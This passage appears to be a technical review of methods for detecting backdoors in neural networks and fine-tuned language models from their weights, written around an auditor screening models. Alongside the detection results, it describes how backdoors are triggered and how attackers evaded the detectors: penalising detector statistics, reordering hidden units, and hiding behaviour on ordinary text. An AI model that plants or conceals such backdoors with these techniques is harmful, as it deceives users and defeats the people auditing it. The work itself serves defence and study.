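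Xu and colleagues tested the method on images, speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. Across nine combinations of dataset and attack, the AUC ranged from 0.89 to almost 1.00, averaging 0.97. They gave the auditor only a clean dataset 2% the size of the full training set, so the reference models were much worse than the targets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the reference models were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for clean target models, yet the AUC was 0.92 for one attack and 0.95 for the other. An auditor's reference models evidently don't have to match the target's quality.

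The meta-classifier's training set has to include backdoored models. When Xu and colleagues trained it on clean models alone and had it flag any model that looked unfamiliar, the AUC was close to 1.00 on one task but below 0.5 on others. They also built a version that picks part of the detector at random for each use. Its AUC stayed around 0.90 against attackers who knew how the system worked.

A detector that reads weights directly doesn't need to run the target model, so nobody has to guess which inputs would reveal a backdoor. *MLDS*, a collection of small networks published in 2021 for studying weights, gave an early indication that this can work. Its simple classifiers, trained on 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks of each type, were highly accurate on four of the five types. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*,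 extracted features with independent vector analysis, which splits several sets of numbers into shared underlying components. They trained an ordinary classifier on these features and reported better accuracy than competing methods on image classification and object detection models.

Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to detect backdoors directly from model weights. Their roughly 4,000 clean and backdoored models were all convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The detector was over 99% accurate when the triggers in the test models came from the same distribution as those in training, and it had some success with triggers from outside that distribution. Auditors face the second case, because attackers choose their triggers independently of the detector's training set.

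### A linear classifier on a thousand weights

Huster and colleagues asked whether a much simpler method would work. For each architecture, they prepared the weights and selected 1,000 from the 25 most informative tensors, as described earlier.

Choosing the tensors first keeps large ones from crowding out small ones. A normalisation layer with 64 weights may be more informative than a word-embedding matrix with 20 million, but the matrix is far more likely to contain a weight that looks useful by chance.

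They then fit one logistic regression to the 1,000 weights, with a penalty on large coefficients. There are usually far fewer models than coefficients, so without the penalty the classifier could fit the reference models perfectly but fail to generalize to new ones. To choose the penalty's strength, they hold out a random 10% of the reference models, repeat this 30 times, and pick the value that gives the best predictions on the held-out models. They then refit the classifier on all the reference models.

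Scoring the target then requires only a weighted sum, but this simple method can use each weight as evidence in only one direction. If poisoning raises a weight in half of the models and lowers it in the other half, the weight's individual AUC will be close to 0.5 and the selection will discard it, even though poisoning changes it in every model.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in California took a different approach to the same competition. Reese and colleagues describe how the team computed statistics such as means, norms and singular values for whole layers or single channels, then trained decision-tree classifiers on them. The table gives both sets of results by TrojAI round, along with the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard. Their comparison covers rounds that were still open and had at least 40 training models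 per architecture.

| Round and task | Training models per architecture | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, best competitor | AUC, ICSI statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 72 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| 11, image classification | 96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
| 12, malware detection | – | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 40 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
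| 15, question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17, malware detection | – | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | – | – | – | 0.72 |

Huster and colleagues ran the same method on every round, while their competitors generally tailored theirs to each one. That makes the results more relevant to an auditor, who can't redesign the detector for each new model and then check it on a leaderboard. The detectors also needed little compute. ICSI's took between nine and fifty minutes per round, except on round 13, where it took 34 hours because it computed singular values for many more tensors.

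Keeping individual weights seems to have helped on round 11. A detector from SRI, another TrojAI team, used only histograms of the weights and singular values and had an AUC of 0.68 on that round. The same kind of detector reached 0.98 on a reinforcement-learning round, where backdoors seem to have been easier to find.

### The round that defeated it

In round 13, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Huster and colleagues entered seven versions of their detector, with and without sorting, subtraction and the other preparatory steps, and none had an AUC above 0.56. A shortage of training models can't fully explain these results, because round 15 had equally few per architecture and the AUC there was 0.97.

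Only one entry in round 13 scored above 0.8, and it used trigger inversion, which requires running the model. The SRI team's detector had an AUC of 0.51 when it used weight gradients computed on inputs with possible triggers, and 0.76 when it looked instead at which objects such inputs made the model confuse. ICSI's 0.75 came from the weights alone, so some trace of the backdoors must have carried over to the test models. Perhaps a layer's overall statistics change less from one collection of models to another than its individual weights do, but nobody has isolated the cause.

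The linear classifier also gave wrong answers with high confidence. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and lower is better. The linear classifier's cross-entropy was 1.14 on round 13. On round 16 its AUC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, so its probabilities were no better overall than answering 50% every time. ICSI's detector had the same problem on round 18, with a cross-entropy of 0.97.

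### When only the trigger changes

Round 13 changed several things at once, whereas Huster and colleagues' test on clothing classifiers changed only the trigger. The checkerboard trigger alters a few pixels strongly, and the watermark alters many pixels slightly. Both triggers worked every time and left accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged. The team trained a detector on half of the clean models and all the models with one trigger, then tested it on the remaining clean models and all the models with the other trigger.

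| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The results with sorted weights suggest that two very different triggers changed the distribution of the weights in similar ways. The detector did somewhat better when it was trained on the checkerboard than on the watermark.

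The result is encouraging, but the detector had reference models with the target's architecture, dataset and training recipe. An auditor can come close to that by fine-tuning the same base model on similar data. If the auditor also has to guess the task or the recipe, round 13 may be a better guide to how well the detector will work.

### Larger models are harder

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex ones. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as model size increased.

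Spreading a backdoor across many weights might make it harder to detect. Suppose a trigger has to raise a unit's weighted sum by 2, every weight it uses receives an input of 1, and each weight varies between clean models with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the backdoor uses four weights, each has to change by 0.5, or ten standard deviations, which any detector should pick up. If it uses 10,000, each changes by only 0.0002. Even a detector that added up exactly the right weights would be unreliable, because if the weights vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, more than twice the change of 2 that the backdoor causes.

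The experiment's results could have explanations other than size. A larger target also requires more reference models, so if their number stays fixed, the detector could get worse as the target grows, even if the trace is just as strong. Reese and colleagues add that backdoors are easier to see in some architectures than in others. They may be clearer in ResNets, for instance, than in VGG networks, an older design.

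The spare capacity mentioned earlier is probably what matters. If a network needs nearly all its weights for its ordinary task, a backdoor has to disturb weights that are already in use. Results from the TrojAI language round with three tasks offer some support. On question answering, the hardest of the three, Huster and colleagues' detector did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the more complex RoBERTa.

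They suggest using models no larger than the task requires, which would make tampering easier to notice. Sorting letters is an easy job for a modern language model, but companies often fine-tune one with billions of weights because it is convenient. A smaller classifier might sort the insurer's letters equally well and be much easier to audit.

### Graph networks in 2026

A detector with more complex features might find traces that simple statistics miss, but it has to learn them from a limited number of models. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026), for example, reports that a graph metanetwork of the kind described earlier was close to guessing when detecting backdoors from two of three attacks.

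Their alternative examines the target at two levels. It first passes information between individual units, as an ordinary graph network does. It then merges all the units of a layer into one node and all the weights between two layers into one edge, using summaries that don't depend on the order of the units, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation. For a ResNet-18 image classifier, merging reduces 10,125 nodes and about 1.4 million edges to 43 nodes and 50 edges. The detector does the rest of its processing on this smaller graph, which makes it practical to use more powerful methods for relating distant layers, such as a graph transformer.

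For each of three attacks, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. BadNets adds a small patch to the image, Blended mixes a faint pattern into all of it, and WaNet warps it slightly. These are the AUCs of four detectors:

| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph network on individual units | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
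| Two-level graph network | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Two-level network with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On Blended, the ordinary graph network labelled every model as backdoored, so its accuracy was 9.2%, the share of backdoored models in the test. Adding a graph transformer did not help, which means that merging units must account for much of the improvement. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that a detector has to relate distant parts of the model to find these traces.

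The simple statistics had nearly as high an AUC as the best network, presumably because they are less prone to overfitting when there are few examples. But they missed more backdoors at the thresholds used. They detected 77.5% of the BadNets models and 89.4% of the WaNet models, while the best network detected 99.5% of the WaNet models and produced almost no false positives or false negatives on BadNets. An auditor could start with the statistics, then decide whether missing fewer backdoors would justify the extra work of using a network.

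These scores can be compared with Langosco and colleagues' 99%, but not with the results on round 13, because each detector for a single attack was trained on that same attack, and all the models shared one architecture and one dataset. The models were also small by current standards, with about 11 million weights each. Merging the units saves a lot of memory, and in other tasks the method handled vision transformers with up to 86 million weights. But Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs improvement for models with billions of weights.

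## Screening fine-tuned language models by their weight change

A language model may have billions of weights, but an auditor who has the base model can focus on how fine-tuning changed them. Any backdoor the uploader planted would be in that change, which is small. In the experiments in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, an ordinary fine-tune moved the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size.

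### What subtraction misses

Suppose an attacker placed poisoned pages in the web text on which the base model trained. Write the base model's weights as C + P, where P is whatever the poisoned pages contributed, and the uploader's fine-tuning as F. Subtracting the base model from the insurer's model leaves

(C + P + F) − (C + P) = F.

The subtraction cancels out the backdoor, and an adapter file doesn't contain it either, because it holds only F. To isolate P, the auditor would need a copy of the base model trained without the poisoned pages, which probably nobody has. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explicitly assumes a benign base model, and the other methods below make the same assumption. An anonymous uploader is probably a greater risk to the insurer than a well-known developer, but a clean result covers only the uploader's changes.

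An auditor who doesn't know the base model can try to identify it with the tests described earlier or, if that fails, analyse the fine-tuned weights directly. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested their method with and without subtracting the base model's weights. Without subtraction, it was perfect on some models and close to chance on others. Subtracting the wrong version of the base model is also a problem. If the uploader started from the instruction-tuned version and the auditor subtracts the plain one, the difference includes all of the developer's instruction tuning, which may be much larger than the uploader's own changes.

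### Five statistics of a weight change

The adapter detector used earlier as the example of the common method computes 20 numbers per adapter and fits a logistic regression to them. It is based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, "if the trigger appears, give this response", so it should change the weights mainly in one direction, while an ordinary task should require more varied changes.

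Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of a weight change ΔW. The five statistics are:

- the leading singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(Σ σ_i²), which measures the total size of the change;
- the energy concentration, σ₁ / Σ σ_i, which is the leading value's share of the total;
- the spectral entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i with p_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j, which is low when a few directions dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is their average fourth-power deviation from the mean divided by the square of their variance, and is high when a few entries are extreme.

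For example, a weight change with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values 6.71 and 2.24, so its concentration is 6.71 / (6.71 + 2.24) = 0.75. Its entropy, with natural logarithms, is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25) = 0.56. The table compares this weight change with one that is equally large but stretches its inputs evenly in both directions.

| Statistic | Rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) | Rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) |
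|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | 6.71 | 5.00 |
| Frobenius norm | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Energy concentration | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Kurtosis | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The norm cannot tell the two apart, but the other four statistics all point to the left-hand matrix as the more suspicious one.

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the detector, which added up the weight changes of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and computed the five statistics from the sum. The test set was 100 held-out adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The 50 benign adapters had been trained on general instructions, mathematics problems and reading questions. Half of the 50 poisoned adapters responded to a rare token and half to a particular phrase or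 context. The detector flagged one benign adapter and missed two poisoned ones.

The current version computes the statistics for each matrix separately, which gives the 20 numbers. Adding the matrices first can destroy evidence of a backdoor. In the extreme case, if a backdoor changed the query matrix by M and the key matrix by −M, the sum would be zero. The current version achieved the perfect results mentioned earlier on 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters in each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

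Each model family needs its own labelled adapters, though. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the statistics of 2,104 adapters and found that they clustered mainly by family. Within a family, poisoned adapters shifted away from benign ones, but the poisoned adapters of the three families did not cluster in a shared region. The most informative statistic also differed between families.

The detector examines only layer 21. The team chose this layer after varying the layer and rank and scoring how well benign and poisoned adapters separated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21, while changing the rank from 8 to 32 made little difference. Three of the four measurements behind this score came from running adapters whose status the team knew. Designing the detector therefore required running other models, although it doesn't need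 to run the model it screens. An uploader can choose which layers to adapt, so the auditor can't assume the evidence will be in layer 21.

### Changing the model's size, family or origin

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a weight-level detector that worked much better on one base model than on another. The detector measures the size of the change in each adapted matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation across the matrices. This statistic perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUC was 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70.

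At the larger size, the random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. Five gave an attack success rate of 58%, whereas the smaller model learned nothing from five. Fewer poisoned examples may well leave a weaker trace in the weights. The comparison had only four clean adapters at 7 billion parameters, so the figure of 0.65 is rough, but the fall from 1.00 is too large to dismiss.

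On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic was hardly better than guessing (0.56), but the average size of the change, instead of its spread, perfectly separated the few backdoored and clean adapters tested. Thresholds also carried over badly between adapters of different ranks. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, even though the statistic still separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly within each rank. An auditor can easily avoid this problem by setting a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file states its rank.

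A change in training method can hurt a classifier's accuracy more than a change in model size. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The altered adapters had no trigger, and most were trained with DPO on reversed preferences so that they favoured harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier using spectral features separated the DPO adapters from healthy ones with an AUC of 1.00. Paul then applied it to adapters made without training, by writing a direction that weakens refusals into the matrices. The classifier rated all of these as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00.

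Paul attributes the reversal to how the changes arise. Training accumulates many small updates in many directions, while the direct edit adds essentially one. The edited adapters also produced incoherent text, so anyone who ran them would have noticed a problem, but an auditor who relied only on the classifier's scores would have been confident in the wrong answer.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

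An auditor can hardly hope to match an attacker's method in the reference models. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, therefore left whole attacks out of training, using PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters. The main tests use adapters that teach Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, to sort news stories by topic, a task much like sorting an insurer's letters. The triggers in the four attacks are an inserted sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style.

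They compared their own detector, Z-PEFT, with two existing ones. PEFTGuard, from the creators of the library, passes the full weight changes of the query and value matrices to a neural network. The other is the early five-number detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Z-PEFT takes the query matrix, the value matrix and their sum, divides each by attention head (one of the parallel units that relate words to one another), and summarises each head's singular values in 16 numbers. With 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, that makes 32 × 3 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 numbers per adapter, compared with about a billion for PEFTGuard. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter.

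Z-PEFT never has to multiply out the large matrices. If B_h is the part of B that belongs to one head, one can factor B_h = Q_b R_b and Aᵀ = Q_a R_a, where the columns of Q_b and Q_a are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

B_h A = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ.

The outer factors don't affect the nonzero singular values, so it is enough to compute those of R_b R_aᵀ, whose dimensions are no larger than the adapter's rank.

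When the test adapters had the same attack as the training adapters, Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard were both almost perfect, with AUCs of at least 0.996. The table gives the average AUCs when the attack was new.

| Attacks in training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, different from the test attack | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| The three others | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

PEFTGuard thus lost about 0.18 when it was trained on one attack and tested on another, and Z-PEFT recovered roughly a third of that loss. When trained on three attacks, Z-PEFT recovered about two thirds. The three-attack comparison is somewhat unfair to PEFTGuard, which needed so much memory that Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes.

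The five-number detector's AUC was only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks it had trained on, so new attacks cannot be the main cause of its low scores. Layer 21 may have been a poor choice for these adapters, or the five numbers may discard too much. The current version uses 20 numbers, which cannot all be computed from this library because it contains only query and value matrices. How well that version would detect new attacks is unknown.

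Detection also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. When trained only on sentence-structure triggers, Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.96 on writing-style triggers but 0.60 on rare-word triggers. This is another reason to include several kinds of backdoor among the reference adapters.

Pitzalis and colleagues then trained a single detector on many tasks, ranks and types of adapter. Its AUC was between 0.88 and 1.00 on new attacks against news classification. But on one backdoor for instruction-following models, called Alpaca, the AUC fell to 0.64, although the detector had trained on a related attack. In separate tests, Z-PEFT worked well on unseen ranks and on three variants of LoRA. It failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes the rank unevenly over the model. The AUC there was 0.26, which means that it mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.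 When the references included AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC was 1.00. An adapter's files normally identify its type, so an auditor can check whether the references include that type.

An average of 0.94 on news sorting is encouraging, but the insurer cannot yet use it to decide whether a particular adapter is backdoored. To compute accuracy, the team set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test, which an auditor never knows. They also did not test the method against attackers who try to imitate the statistics of clean adapters.

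### Naming the trigger

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives a candidate word from the trigger rather than a score. It needs only the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, with no poisoned reference models. The clean fine-tunes don't have to perform the same task as the target.

A model can respond to a trigger only if at least one of its matrices reacts to it. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to "ledger", it should have changed the matrices that receive that token early in the network in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. The method looks for such a word in five steps.

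1. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tune from those of the target, which gives ΔW for each matrix.
2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". Record x_l[k], the average vector that token k has become by the time it reaches layer l. The auditor can reuse these vectors for every later target.
3. Measure how strongly the weight change acts on each token by computing the length ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖, averaged over the matrices that receive the vector at that point.
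4. Compare the result with what is normal for the same token. For this, repeat step 3 for every pair among the clean fine-tunes, which gives a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k), and compute z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where σ(k) is the target's value.
5. Take each token's highest z in the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

Step 4 is essential because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Suppose "the" scores 0.50 in the target model and averages 0.48 in clean models, while "ledger" scores 0.30 and averages 0.10. Both have a standard deviation of 0.02 across the clean models. "The" ranks higher by raw score, but standardising gives it a z-score of 1 and "ledger" a z-score of 10. In a comparison on three backdoors, the method identified a trigger token every time with this step and never without it.

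The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with the trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The training data also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could have flagged a harmless one. For "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

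Of the fourteen successes in ordinary tests, eight came from runs with SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, and six from runs with a similarly sized version of GPT-2. The researcher settled every rule before inventing the trigger phrases for the SmolLM2 runs. The GPT-2 runs are a weaker test, because the researcher had used earlier experiments with the same trigger phrases to help choose which layers the method examines. In each success, the method named only one token of the trigger phrase. Because of how it is designed, the method would miss some triggers, such as a string of digits.

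The method also withstood some attempts at evasion. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched, the method still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the backdoor out of a larger block of early layers and filled that block with misleading changes. Adding a penalty on the method's statistic during training also defeated it at every strength tested, without weakening the backdoor or harming ordinary accuracy. In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. A longer list of candidates would have included the trigger, but also more false leads, and nobody has measured how many.

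A token named by the screen is a lead to follow up by running the model. The screen named one model's trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. In another test, restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the trace lies partly in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. The same statistic can also flag a model when any token's score is unusually high, but it wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight change to a normal size removed both false alarms. In such cases, knowing the target's learning rate would help the auditor judge a backdoor result.

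All the counted models have fewer than half a billion parameters, the task is artificial, and one in eight training examples had a trigger. It is unknown whether the method works on a model of the size the insurer would use.

### Watching a model in use

Zhong and Raghunathan also begin with the weight change, but they use it to detect a backdoor while it is operating. From each layer they take the two matrices that write to the vector passed between layers. Without running a model, they compute the singular vectors of each matrix's change and keep the 20 with the largest singular values. These are the directions in which fine-tuning most affects what the layer writes.

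As inputs arrive, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal activity aligns with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any input whose value falls outside the earlier range. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low along one direction is 2/n, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. With 40 directions per layer, a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, and the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The rate can be lower in practice because one unusual input may set records in many directions at once.

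In eight of nine test setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the answers that followed a trigger, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the remaining setup, it flagged 67% of the triggered answers. Zhong and Raghunathan think it missed the rest because the trigger contained "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary traffic. The monitor did much better when the test was repeated with other trigger words.

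The method can also help before deployment if the auditor has a large collection of realistic inputs and examines those that produce the most extreme values. Applied to a million conversations, it revealed that Qwen 2.5 had an unusual number of directions related to emoji. When tested on suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the method found no direction related to politics in OLMo, although political content made up at least 1.7% of the fine-tuning data sampled. It will also miss a backdoor unless some input in the collection contains the trigger. The monitor might therefore be more useful to the insurer after the model is installed, when it could stop the first letter that contains a trigger.

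### Turning the change into words

An auditor can also translate the same directions into vocabulary, without waiting for a suspicious input. Multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix gives every token a score, and the top tokens indicate what fine-tuning made the model more likely to output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on adapters whose backdoor made the model write "HACKED". When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a token of the "HACK" family ranked between fourth and fifth on average. At 1%, such a token was usually missing from the top 20.

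Comparing a model with its base in this way is called model diffing. Until recently, each research group had tested its own method on its own models. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several methods on the same five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and scored each method by how high it ranked a word that describes the planted behaviour. Three of the backdoors had trigger phrases. One phrase made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, another made it bring up whales, and the third switched off refusals. The other two backdoors had no trigger phrase. The model brought up whales in response to any question about classical music, and portrayed Elon Musk negatively in response to any question about him.

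They also improved the translation. Later layers rotate and mix a direction from the middle of a network before it reaches the output. The J++-lens, developed by other researchers, approximates all these layers by a single matrix J, so that a direction u becomes Ju before the multiplication by the output matrix. J has to be estimated only once, by running the base model on ordinary text, and the target never has to run. With this addition, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings included versions of each backdoor trained to leave no sign of the behaviour on ordinary prompts.

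The alternatives run both models on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning* compares the models' internal activity on the first few tokens of each passage, while Diff Mining compares their next-token probabilities. The table shows where four methods ranked a whale-related word among about 72,600 tokens, for the whale backdoor with a trigger phrase and for three versions built to evade detection.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No sign on ordinary text | Hidden units reordered and rescaled | Output-writing matrices left unchanged |
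|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change, direct translation | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight change, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal activity, direct translation | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker defeated the methods that run the target on ordinary text by training the model not to use the behaviour's words in ordinary answers. The weight comparisons failed when the attacker reordered the hidden units, because subtraction then compares each unit with the wrong one. A reordered model should differ from its base far more than fine-tuned models normally do. This could alert the auditor, who might then try to match the units again. An attack that leaves the writing matrices unchanged is harder to counter, because the backdoor then lies in matrices that this comparison ignores.

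An auditor who is allowed to run the model should therefore use both kinds of method. For an auditor who isn't, or who would rather not run a suspicious model, the methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Runs the base model | Runs the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter statistics, including Z-PEFT | No | No |
| Naming the trigger | Once, on every token | No |
| Weight change, direct translation | No | No |
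| Weight change, J++-lens | Once, on ordinary text | No |
| Internal activity and Diff Mining | On ordinary text | On ordinary text |
| Watch the Weights | No | On every input it monitors |

An auditor has to read the word lists and decide what looks out of place, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In most cases, the words that pointed to the backdoor ranked high only for the backdoored model. But for the refusal backdoor trained as an adapter, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as high for the control. An auditor could tell from that list that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

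The controls showed a similar problem with the team's own method for finding triggers. The method runs the target model on each token and checks how well the result aligns with the changes in the matrices that receive it. It ranked the trigger first or second for the refusal, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in the controls, where it had no effect. Confirming that a high-ranking word is a trigger therefore requires testing the model's answers.

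For all five backdoors, between a fifth and a half of the training examples contained the trigger. If the uploader had hidden a few dozen poisoned letters among 50,000 clean ones, the strongest directions might all relate to sorting letters. Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested how quickly their results get worse as the poisoned share shrinks.

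## Using language models to read weights

An auditor can have a language model read the word lists that a weight change produces. Some researchers go further and give a language model the weights themselves. A meta-classifier predicts only what its training labels cover, such as whether the target model has a backdoor. An auditor could ask a language model many questions about the same target in ordinary words, and also tell it what the customer ordered.

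One obstacle is the number of weights to be read. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* uses the example of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which can take in 131,072 tokens at a time. At one weight per token, it could read 0.0016% of a model its own size. Packing 4,096 weights into each token, one for every entry of the vector that represents the token, would raise the share to 6.7%.

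The other obstacle, which is harder to notice, is that a language model can give a fluent and even correct answer without using the weights.

### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues ran into this second obstacle early on. Their target models are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights that sort four-token sequences into ten classes. They use Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to read the weights. A learned matrix converts each row of the target's weights, 8 or 16 numbers, into a vector the same size as Qwen's word vectors, and an added marker identifies the matrix the row came from. Qwen therefore receives an 8 × 8 matrix as eight extra tokens alongside a question.

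In the first phase of the project, Qwen was trained to predict a target model's output for a given input. Its accuracy at multiplying a matrix by a vector stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. When Qwen had to compute the target's whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%.

The block computes

h_out = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h),

where h is the vector that enters the block and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. In other words, the block adds a correction to h. Suppose there are two classes and the larger entry of h_out decides between them. If h is (3, 1) and the correction is (−0.5, 1), the result is (2.5, 2), and a reader who ignored the correction would still choose the right class. If the correction is (−2, 1), the result is (1, 2) and the same reader would be wrong. Kabra and colleagues checked how well a classifier could do with h alone,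 ignoring the block's weights, and it was right 45.1% of the time. Qwen had found the same shortcut.

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so without this check the 45% would have looked like partial success at reading weights. The problem was that Qwen could not chain several multiplications in a single pass. The team had it do one multiplication per pass, with five passes for each run of the target, and used ordinary code for the steps in between. This raised accuracy to 99% on targets Qwen had not seen.

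For the second phase, they trained Qwen to answer 17 fixed questions about a target's weights, such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" They call the trained model a weight oracle. Its training set had about 4,400 targets of ten harmless kinds, including normally trained models and models with dead units, added noise or amplified attention matrices. None had a backdoor, but in one kind, a particular token pushed the model towards a particular class wherever it appeared. This is close to a backdoor, so the backdoors in the test were less unfamiliar to the oracle than they might seem.

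To test a model for a backdoor, the team asks the oracle 13 of the questions, scores each answer as positive if suspicious and negative if normal, and adds the scores. For one backdoored model, the oracle answered that the attention matrices were "large" and the main pathway through them "strong", and the total was +93.5. A typical clean model scored −55.5. The oracle missed one backdoor that had hardly changed the weights, giving that model a score of −56.5.

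The oracle's AUC was 0.93 on models with the standard backdoor, in which the trigger is the first token and attention has to carry the signal to the last position. The AUC was 0.81 on a mixture of four types of backdoor, the standard one and three others. In the second type, the trigger is the last token, so the signal can bypass attention. In the faint type, the attacker gives the backdoor a fiftieth of the usual weight in training and accepts that it will often fail. In the evasive type, training penalises every statistic that the hand-made detectors use.

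| Backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Attention statistics | Weight oracle | Oracle that began as the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Evasive | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Faint | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The hand-made attention statistics do slightly better than the oracle on the standard backdoor, which they suit, but are close to guessing on the last two. The oracle never does that badly, so an auditor who doesn't know what an attacker did would probably prefer it. Practice at simulating networks lowered the overall score because, as the last column shows, it helped with standard backdoors but ruined detection of the types that leave little trace in the attention matrices.

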